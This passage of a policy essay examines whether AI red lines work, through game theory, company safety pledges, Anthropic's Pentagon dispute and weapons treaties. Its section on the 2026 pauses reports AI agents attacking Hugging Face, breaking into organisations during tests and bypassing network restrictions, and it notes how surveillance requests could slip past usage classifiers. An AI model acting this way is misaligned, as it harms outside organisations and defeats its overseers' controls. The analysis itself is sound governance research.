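The right-hand side is the reward for racing, the extra prize a country can expect from its better chance of coming first. In the example it is 0.4 × 10 = 4. The shared cost was 2, so racing paid. If the shared cost is 6 instead, the table becomes:

| | Country 2 restrains | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 restrains** | 7, 7 | −3, 5 |
| **Country 1 races** | 5, −3 | 1, 1 |

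Martin and Kelly's conclusion now holds. If its rival holds back, a country gets 7 by doing the same and only 5 by racing, so nobody has to threaten a penalty. But mutual racing is stable too, because a country that holds back alone gets −3 instead of 1. With these numbers, restraint is worthwhile only if a country thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to hold back. This threshold is the reward for racing divided by the shared cost, or 4/6, so a shared cost of 40 would lower it to 10%.

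Wagman (2026) makes the same point in general terms in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, arguing that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. The second half of Martin and Kelly's case therefore matters as much as the first, but David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, rejects it, saying of China that "we don't have trust and we can't verify" (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026).

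The two governments may also disagree about the payoffs. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries perceive the same risks and rewards, but according to Chan, Chinese policymakers seem to think AI is a long way from improving itself beyond human control. If Washington put the shared cost at 6 and Beijing put it at 2, China would race whatever the United States did. The United States could foresee this and would then race as well, despite its greater fear of catastrophe, since 1 is better than −3. Chan does see limited signs that Beijing is taking large-scale threats more seriously, with cybersecurity one of its main concerns.

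People also disagree about how large the reward for racing is. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", which implies that coming first is worth far more than coming second. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely after American ones. They learn from American models and from methods that American laboratories have already shown to work. If the United States slowed down, they would have less to learn from, so the American lead might shrink less than many people expect. In the example, raising the restrained country's chance of coming first from 10% to 40% cuts the reward for racing from 4 to 1, so even the lower shared cost of 2 would justify restraint.

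That argument may persuade Washington, but Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. In an earlier essay for Lawfare, he and Simon Goldstein argued that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, because both powers would then get transformative AI at around the same time and neither could dominate the other.

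Repeated dealings help less than they do in most negotiations. Normally, a country that cheats has to fear later retaliation. But Abraham and colleagues treat AGI as a one-time event that ends the game, so the threat of retaliation deters cheating only if the game is likely enough to continue. Suppose the shared cost is 2 and that, in each round before AGI arrives, mutual restraint earns each country 1 more than mutual racing, while racing alone earns 3 more. Under their formula, the threat of permanent retaliation keeps both countries in line if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any round, but fails if the chance is 50%. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) is more pessimistic. Its basic game between the United States and China ends in mutual sabotage, and repetition makes the competition worse. Cooperation can become possible once the model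 includes existential and systemic risks that build up over time.

Martin and Kelly are therefore right if both governments believe that the shared danger outweighs the reward for racing, and if each can check on the other. Nobody has measured these payoffs, and public statements by Trump and his advisers suggest that they do not think the danger outweighs the reward. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from an ethics and AI group at KU Leuven in Belgium, makes the more defensible claim that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest under specific conditions. It leaves open whether those conditions hold today.

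### When a breach pays

If they don't hold, a rule needs penalties, and the penalties have to be large and likely enough to matter. Let *G* be what an offender gains from a breach, *p* the chance that somebody detects it, *q* the chance that somebody punishes it once detected, and *L* the offender's loss from the punishment. A breach pays when

*G* > *p* × *q* × *L*.

If a violator gains 10 from a breach and loses 50 when punished, a 30% chance of detection and a 50% chance of punishment after detection make the expected loss 0.3 × 0.5 × 50 = 7.5, so the breach is worthwhile. If governments become more willing to act on what inspectors find, and the chance of punishment after detection rises to 80%, the expected loss is 12. The breach is then no longer worthwhile, even though the chance of detection and the penalty are unchanged.

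Because the three factors multiply, a low value for one limits the effect of the other two. If governments punish only one in ten of the breaches they detect, the expected loss is only 5 even with perfect detection. Legislators can easily write harsher penalties into law, but harsher sanctions usually also do more harm to the government imposing them, which may make it hesitate. Doubling the loss from 50 to 100 leaves the expected loss unchanged if the chance of punishment falls from 50% to 25%.

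Even certain punishment would not deter a state that stood to gain more from a breach than it would lose. A lasting lead over every rival, for example, might be worth 100 to a state that faced a certain loss of 50. A state that had built superintelligence might also be strong enough to prevent anyone from punishing it. Enforcers would therefore have to catch such a state during its preparations, while its gain is still uncertain and it is still vulnerable to punishment.

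### The false-alarm problem

A second weakness of detection is that when breaches are rare, most alarms can be false. Suppose inspectors screen 1,000 sites, five of which are breaking the rule, using a method that flags 90% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of compliant sites. On average, it will flag 4.5 of the five violators and about 50 of the 995 compliant sites, so fewer than five of the roughly 54 alarms will be real.

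A government that knows roughly eleven out of twelve alarms are false won't impose sanctions because of an alarm alone. In the deterrence condition, the chance of detection is then 90%, but the chance of punishment after detection may be close to zero. Accusing 50 innocent companies or laboratories in every round of screening would also use up political support for the inspections.

The usual response to false alarms is to test again. If the inspectors put the 54 flagged sites through a second test that is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently, about four real breaches and two or three false alarms remain. Those are few enough to investigate on site, but the two tests together miss about one violator in five. It is also hard to make the second test's mistakes independent. If a site triggered the first alarm because its agents lawfully add copies when traffic is heavy, a second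 test that also looks for new copies will flag it again. The second test would have to look at something else, such as the approvals for those copies.

### What a clear line does by itself

The economist Thomas Schelling gave a reason to think that a prohibition partly enforces itself. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. Many chose Grand Central Station at noon. That answer was right only because each person expected others to think of it. Schelling called such solutions focal points, and argued that limits in war work in a similar way. Enemies can both recognize "no gas" as a limit without negotiating, while "some gas" raises the question of how much.

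A clear red line helps enforcers as well as those they watch. When a rule is vague, each government has to decide whether a given act was serious enough to respond to, and each can find a reason to wait. When the line is clear, governments know when to react and can expect others to do the same, so none has to bear the burden of punishment alone. One former researcher at a leading AI company, interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Such a line also stops harmless or beneficial work, but it leaves no room to argue for an exception.

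The deterrence condition can show how large this advantage is. If a clear line raised the chance of punishment from 50% to 80%, that alone would make the breach in the earlier example unprofitable. But this works only for breaches that somebody notices. If the chance of detection fell from 30% to 20%, the expected loss would drop to 8 and the breach would be profitable again. Soldiers know when an enemy has used gas on them, but an unauthorised copy of an AI system can run on a rented server with no victim to report it.

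## Do red lines without legal force change conduct?

A red line without legal force can still change conduct if someone the offender depends on responds to a breach. For example, a customer can leave, a journal can reject a paper, or an investor can withhold money. Researchers have counted soft-law texts on AI and scored companies on their promises, but the best evidence comes from the few cases where someone reached a red line and had to decide whether to cross it.

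### What early soft law on AI left out

Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University made the largest early survey of soft law on AI, which they describe in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*. Their database holds 634 soft law "programmes" for governing AI from 2001 to 2019, ranging from corporate principles to government guidelines and technical standards. They built it with a scoping review, a broad search meant to map what exists in a field. In a Carnegie Council interview, *Enfoques de Derecho indicativo para la gobernanza de la IA* (2021), Gutierrez said they wanted to find every use of soft law to govern AI, whatever the issue, institution or jurisdiction. They labelled each programme with up to 107 variables and themes.

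Only about 30% of the programmes publicly mention any mechanism for enforcing or implementing them. *Soft law 2.0*, an account of the same database on the OECD's AI policy site, uses a broad definition of mechanism that includes staff training, a budget or an internal committee, as well as checks by third parties. A company that promised to train its engineers could qualify even if nobody outside could tell whether the training changed anything. The figure may also miss organisations that enforced their programmes without saying so publicly.

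Only 12 of the 634 programmes, under 2%, were voluntary moratoriums or bans, while 79% were principles, recommendations or strategies. Most people who wrote early soft law on AI evidently gave little public thought to enforcement. The database covers texts rather than behaviour, so it can't show whether anybody followed the programmes, and it ends almost three years before ChatGPT came out.

### What companies promised governments

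Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that companies had done what they promised. The White House had obtained eight commitments from AI companies from July 2023 onwards, on matters such as outside testing, watermarking and the security of model weights. The researchers divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and searched for public information on 16 companies up to the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own publications, without leaks or press reports, were enough to show that it had kept its promise, and 0 otherwise.

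The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, took the top six places. Scores were lowest on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company with excellent security has good reasons to keep the details private, and some signatories hardly develop models of their own, so 17% probably understates how well companies protect their weights, though outsiders can't tell by how much. High scores are ambiguous too, since OpenAI might have tested its models and reported their limitations without any promise to the White House. Wang and colleagues want companies to publish a report, perhaps six months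 after making a commitment, to help show what they did differently because of it.

Sixteen companies went further at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, agreeing to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. If they could not keep a risk below its threshold, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to the UK government, which co-hosted the summit. This is a prohibition, but each company chooses its own threshold, which the law firm Freshfields describes as the point at which the company itself would deem the risk intolerable. Companies had to take advice from governments only "as appropriate".

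The companies that signed in Seoul were to publish their thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, later listed 12 companies with published policies in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and China's Zhipu all signed but are not on the list. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, later signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* as well, which suggests that a company can sign such statements without doing much. Still, a dozen detailed policies are a real change from early 2023, when no company had one. The Seoul summit can't explain all of that change, since Anthropic published its policy eight months earlier.

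The White House accord of 29 September 2026, which Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, mostly concerns how companies supervise themselves. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it "morally binding". None of these terms forbids a system or a use, so the accord adds no red line. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody set up a way to monitor the 2023 commitments or to tell the public how companies were carrying them out. The accord's auditors could help with this, but whether it does better will depend largely on what they may see and publish.

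### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was the first framework of this kind, and for more than two years it contained the best-known promise by an AI company to pause training. In the original commitment, as quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic said it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise.

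Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. The danger from AI depends on what all developers do. If a careful company pauses while others carry on, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Companies therefore face the same prisoner's dilemma as racing countries. An executive told TIME, as Semafor reports, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

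Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. For now, that means a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Anthropic will delay if it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That delay lasts until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, in which case it will wait until its own protections are as good. Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor's safety is poor or unknown, which is probably the most likely situation. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

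Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, think Anthropic gave up less than it seems. The second version of the policy already had a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protections. Many people still took the pledge as firm, and Anthropic did not correct them. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will now weaken their own promises, and that Anthropic will be more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks because doing so will no longer cause the same scandal. On balance, they still prefer an honest policy to a pledge that Anthropic would not have kept.

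If, as that defence suggests, Anthropic would not have paused with a competitor close behind, the pledge would have failed in the situation where it mattered most. But the pledge does seem to have changed what the company did short of pausing. Anthropic had to have a defined set of protections ready before its models reached the next danger level, and Williams and Freund note that the company put considerable effort into building them. Those protections remain in place, and Anthropic promises to maintain them whatever its competitors do.

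The timing of version 3.0 also shows a weakness of red lines that a company sets for itself, which is that outsiders can't easily tell whether a change makes a rule better or just more convenient for the company. One of the old thresholds was a model able to do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that its latest model had not reached this threshold, but added that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a higher one. Anthropic had a respectable reason for redesigning its thresholds, because the burdens that came with reaching one gave it an incentive not to admit that it had.

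Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments. As the UK government summarises them, signatories promise not to develop or deploy a model if mitigations cannot keep its risks below set thresholds, with no exception for when competitors act recklessly. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy looks hard to reconcile with that promise, but no court or agency is responsible for deciding whether the policy breaks it.

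### The pauses of 2026

Within six months of that change, Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company stopped part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted cybersecurity tests run by outsiders and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

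OpenAI paused again in September, when an agent in training bypassed network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, the company stopped that training run and said it would suspend all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters relayed in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had also dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks.

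These decisions are evidence against the idea that competition prevents any company from stopping alone. OpenAI held back a flagship model while racing its competitors, and no law is known to have required it. But most of the pauses followed a specific, embarrassing incident, and the industry soon faced federal investigation and a Senate inquiry, so concern about safety was not the only motive. The pauses were also short or partial, and each company decided for itself when to resume. A few weeks' delay is a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended pause that Anthropic had once promised.

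One pause did come from a threshold OpenAI had set in advance. In August the company said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the shelved model, had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in its own safety framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet tighter controls. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached that level, and two days later it began releasing the model, with the full hacking abilities limited to a small group of testers. The threshold changed how OpenAI released Astra but did not prevent the release.

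### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

In the same week that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, it refused to give up two other red lines. The US Department of Defense wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 26 February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could not "in good conscience accede" to the demand (Fortune, 2026). The company said the Pentagon's new contract language had made "virtually no progress" on either point.

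The Pentagon saw the dispute as a question of who commands the armed forces. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, quoted by Common Dreams, called its demand "a simple, commonsense request" and said no company would dictate the terms on which the military makes operational decisions. He warned that Anthropic's refusal could put troops at risk. Amodei (2026) stressed in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that his company had been the first leading AI developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. In a later statement, Anthropic agreed that operational decisions belong to the military and said its exceptions concerned only broad areas of use.

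When talks failed, Trump ordered the federal government to stop working with Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which would let the government bar its contractors from using Anthropic's products in government work.

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at almost the same time. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI* lists OpenAI's three red lines as mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit. Yet the contract quoted in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* allows "all lawful purposes", subject to the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. OpenAI relies on technical control as well as the contract's wording. The Pentagon can reach the models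 only through the cloud, where OpenAI runs its own safety software, including classifiers (programs that flag forbidden requests). OpenAI says this lets it check independently that nobody crosses the lines. It claimed that its agreement had more safeguards than any earlier one, including Anthropic's, and told the government that Anthropic did not deserve the designation.

OpenAI's method has an advantage over a written promise because the company can observe how people use its model and block requests. It should work better against use in weapons than against surveillance. A request to select a target is fairly easy to recognise, but an analyst compiling files on thousands of citizens could ask for one ordinary-looking summary at a time, so the classifier would have to infer the purpose from the pattern of requests.

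Anthropic's red lines affected Anthropic, which lost its largest government customer in defence work rather than abandon them. They had less effect on the Pentagon, which could turn to another supplier. Nobody outside the government knows whether the Pentagon now conducts less surveillance or uses fewer autonomous weapons than it would have with an unrestricted Claude.

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and the company challenged each designation in a separate court. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for Anthropic on the first designation, finding that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She issued a permanent injunction against it.

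On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that the statute concerns a supplier's conduct, not its motives. They found that the department could reasonably fear Anthropic would alter Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, replied that the law does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

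The second ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but does not bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the federal government. It also lets the government use binding law to punish a company for keeping a non-binding red line. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* observes that officials can now use a power traditionally associated with hostile or compromised suppliers against domestic companies whose restrictions hinder the military. Seventeen former national security officials asked the court to reconsider. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argue in their brief that no company can keep a safety promise if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could lead to a designation. They also note that Hegseth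 announced his decision four days before he signed the formal finding, which suggests to them that he found the reasons afterwards.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests rarely succeed, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, thinks this one has a better chance than most because one judge dissented and the California court had disagreed. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, calls a rehearing likely.

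### Cloning and edited babies

Biologists have had non-binding red lines for longer than AI developers have, and one scientist deliberately crossed one. The story begins in 2001, when France and Germany proposed a treaty against cloning human beings. Almost no government wanted cloned babies, but governments disagreed about cloning embryos for medical research. The United States and its allies on the issue wanted to ban both, while Britain and others wanted to keep the research legal.

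After negotiators gave up on a treaty, the UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on Human Cloning in March 2005, by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit all human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. A government that sees no conflict between dignity and embryo research can read this as permitting such research. Britain voted against the declaration and said it would not change British policy. Two months later, scientists in Newcastle, working under a British licence, announced they had cloned a human embryo.

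Nobody is known to have produced a cloned child. The declaration probably contributed little to this, because many countries ban such cloning by law and the technique fails so often in other mammals that few doctors would risk it.

Heritable genome editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in ways that later generations can inherit, is technically easier. In December 2015 the organisers of an international scientific summit in Washington declared that it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with edited births until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed on the use. No treaty backed this norm among scientists.

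In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. This broke a scientific norm against starting pregnancies with gene-edited embryos. Several foreign scientists had known about his plans, and some had urged him to stop, but none had warned the public. Chinese investigators later found that he had raised his own money to avoid supervision, and a court found that his team had forged ethical approval. He seems to have expected the births to make him famous as a pioneer, so the norm's main sanction, a ruined reputation, did not deter him.

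Scientists condemned He Jiankui within days of his announcement in November 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. His university dismissed him, a journal retracted his article on the ethics of gene editing, and the Chinese authorities banned him for life from public research funding. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted him and two colleagues of practising medicine without a licence, and sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan, about $430,000. A 2003 health ministry rule already forbade what he had done but carried no criminal penalty, so prosecutors had to use a general law on medical practice. China has since made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. Condemnation by scientists disgraced him, but only the state could imprison him, and a third edited child had been born by the time of the trial.

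The norm may have done more to deter the next scientist who wanted to produce edited babies. In 2019 Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, told the journal *Nature* that he wanted to do so too. Rebrikov said he would seek official approval first. Russia's health ministry called the idea premature, and he is not known to have gone ahead. It is impossible to separate the norm's effect from the effects of the ministry's opposition and He Jiankui's prison sentence.

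Another international summit, in London in 2023, called heritable editing "unacceptable at this time", and in May 2025 three professional bodies for gene and cell therapy asked for a ten-year moratorium. Most of the profession therefore still supported the norm at the start of 2026, but some investors were already funding work toward heritable editing. In late 2025 an American company called Preventive disclosed that it had raised about $30 million to study how to edit embryos safely. The company says it will not attempt a birth unless the research shows that the method is safe.

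### Where the pressure comes from

Outside pressure works best when it comes from someone who has nothing to gain from the breach and controls something the offender needs. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, Marchant gives the example of leading journals that publish stem-cell research only from scientists who can show they followed agreed standards. Scientists badly need to publish, and a journal loses little by refusing one paper. *Soft law 2.0* adds grants and insurance as sources of pressure. It also includes fear of government interference, which led video game publishers to create their own age ratings.

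The pressure also has to come before the harm. Journals review a paper after the experiment, which is soon enough to discourage sloppy work but too late for a child already born with edited DNA. Ethics boards and public funders decide beforehand, but He Jiankui evaded the boards with forged documents and the funders with private money. Trying to stop dangerous training runs by threatening a developer's reputation afterwards has the same problem.

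Reputation also depends on whether outsiders can see a company's conduct. The victim of OpenAI's July breach disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Poor protection of model weights has no victim until someone steals them, so a company can leave the weakness unfixed for years without embarrassment.

Customers can press developers to keep their red lines or to drop them. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove its restrictions, and it could do without Anthropic because competing developers could supply it instead. If every leading developer had insisted on the same two exceptions in its contract, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, make do with weaker models or find a legal way to force the companies to drop them.

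The companies that supply computing power may be AI's closest equivalent to the stem-cell journals. A cloud provider could demand evidence of safety before a large training run starts, early enough to affect the developer's conduct, and few developers could manage without a provider. But Microsoft, Google and Amazon, the largest providers, have invested heavily in AI developers and also sell their own models. Unlike a journal rejecting a paper, they would lose a great deal of money by refusing a developer.

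## Have binding weapons bans been obeyed?

Most states have obeyed the treaties against biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, but most of them never tried to get such weapons. The treaties really tested only the few governments that wanted the weapons or already had them. Several of those governments disarmed, but the Soviet Union and Syria cheated, and North Korea withdrew from the nuclear treaty.

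The table compares the three treaties. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the chemical weapons treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites.

| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it bans** | Developing, making, stockpiling or acquiring biological weapons | The same for chemical weapons, and using them; owners must destroy their stocks | Acquiring nuclear weapons, except for the five states that had tested one by 1967 |
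| **Who checks** | No standing body | OPCW inspectors | IAEA inspectors |
| **Who decides that a breach occurred** | Each state for itself, or the UN Security Council after a complaint | The OPCW's member states | The IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors |
| **What can follow** | Whatever the Security Council agrees | Loss of rights in the OPCW; referral to the UN | Loss of IAEA assistance; referral to the Security Council |

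Serious cases under all three treaties can end up at the Security Council, where Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States can each veto a penalty.

### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its parties to make or keep germs and toxins in types or amounts that have no peaceful justification. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb, and it can use the same equipment for both. When governments negotiated the treaty around 1970, the Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory. Western governments doubted that inspectors could tell a vaccine plant from a weapons plant, and thought biological weapons had little military value. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons in 1969.

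The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its weapons programme. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that also made vaccines. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the United States demanded an explanation, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Some respected Western scientists found this plausible, and no government had the right to inspect the site.

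The proof came mainly from people inside the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described his work. In January 1991 the Soviet government let British and American experts visit four sites. Their hosts denied doing any weapons work, but the visitors saw chambers for testing germs in explosions, which aren't needed to make vaccines. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the programme in 1992, 17 years after the treaty took effect. Britain and the United States had pressed Moscow in private because they wanted its cooperation on other matters, and neither took the case to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto.

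In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention. By 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages. States would have declared their biodefence programmes and other relevant laboratories. An international body would have visited some of these, and could have investigated suspected breaches. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that the visits would not catch a determined cheat but would expose secret defence work and companies' trade secrets. Several other governments also had objections, notably over export controls, but most wanted to continue. The American refusal ended the talks because they ran by consensus.

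The American argument was partly right. Legitimate vaccine plants far outnumber secret weapons plants, so most visits would have found nothing, and finding nothing at a site with dual-use equipment would have proved little. But the 1991 visits suggest that experts can learn a good deal even when their hosts lie to them. The protocol would have produced more evidence than the existing treaty, which gives no one the right to visit sites.

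Governments returned to verification in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. It too decides by consensus. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a daily account by the observer Richard Guthrie, describes its meeting in Geneva in August 2026. By the end, delegates had formally or informally agreed on 93.5% of the draft report. That figure overstates their progress, because each paragraph is provisional until states accept the whole text, and the remaining 6.5% contains some of the hardest issues. Iran and Russia had raised objections in earlier sessions, and the United States questioned wording about whether verification measures could be legally binding. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also reports deep disagreement over export controls. Some states want easier access to biological materials and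 equipment, while others want to keep the right to refuse a sale.

The group had already failed to finish in December 2025, as CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) records. Its last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*, and it reports to a conference of all the parties in 2027. The Italian diplomat Leonardo Bencini, who chaired the conference that created the group, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Even an agreement would not bring inspectors soon, because the draft would set up another working group on verification, and delegates were still negotiating what that group may discuss.

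Guthrie nevertheless considers the treaty an underlying success, because biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared fifty years ago, and he gives the treaty much of the credit. He may be right, since the treaty makes it shameful to own such weapons and gives officials who oppose them an argument. But germs are hard to control on a battlefield, and many armies might have avoided them even without a treaty.

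### Chemical weapons: declarations and inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 parties, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. Verification starts with a declaration that each state must make within 30 days of joining, listing any chemical weapons it has, the plants that made them, and the civilian factories that handle certain chemicals above set amounts. The treaty sorts these chemicals into three lists by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. The nerve agent sarin is on the strictest list because it has almost no lawful use. Phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War, is on the loosest because manufacturers use large amounts of it to make plastics.

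In routine inspections, OPCW staff compare states' declarations with what they find. They monitored the destruction plants while the plants were operating, and they visit civilian factories at short notice to check equipment and records. However, routine inspections cover only declared sites, so a state can avoid a routine inspection of a site by not declaring it.

The negotiators created the challenge inspection to deal with hidden sites. Any party can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another party's territory, declared or not, and the accused state can't refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council, made up of 41 member states, can stop a request it considers frivolous or abusive, but only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters majority. The accused state may cover sensitive equipment that has nothing to do with chemical weapons, and it can delay the inspectors' entry to the site for up to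 108 hours after they land in the country. Four and a half days may be long enough to remove some munitions, but probably not every trace of a nerve agent.

No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection. A government that requests one may have to reveal how it learned of the site. If the inspectors find nothing, that government is embarrassed and the suspect appears innocent. The accused state can also request an inspection in return. The power may still deter some cheating, but a state planning a hidden weapons site can see that nobody has used it in almost thirty years.

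The record on declared weapons is much better. Eight states declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, and OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of all of it. Russia, which had the largest stockpile at about 40,000 tonnes, finished in 2017, and the United States finished in July 2023. Both missed the final deadline of 2012 because burning or neutralising old munitions safely was slow, expensive and unpopular with nearby residents. The OPCW responded with reporting requirements and visits rather than penalties.

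### Syria

Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed more than a thousand people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 26 sites. The OPCW announced in 2014 that it had finished destroying the declared stockpile, but it later documented further attacks with sarin and chlorine, as the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat recounts. UN and OPCW investigators repeatedly blamed Syrian government forces, according to i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*. Syria and its ally Russia denied this.

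The Security Council had promised in 2013 to impose measures if Syria broke its obligations. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions. Later that year Russia also vetoed an extension for the joint UN and OPCW team that had been identifying the attackers. The OPCW's members then acted without the Council. In 2018 they voted to let the organisation name those responsible, and in April 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. AP (2026) reports that this was the first time they had punished a member in this way. The suspension came about seven years after the first attack that investigators attributed to the government. i24NEWS calls it largely symbolic, and losing voting rights was unlikely to change the behaviour of a government that was using nerve gas in a civil war.

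The United States bombed a Syrian air base in 2017, and struck other targets with Britain and France in 2018. They acted outside the treaty, which doesn't authorise military force. Syrian forces carried out further chemical attacks after the first strike.

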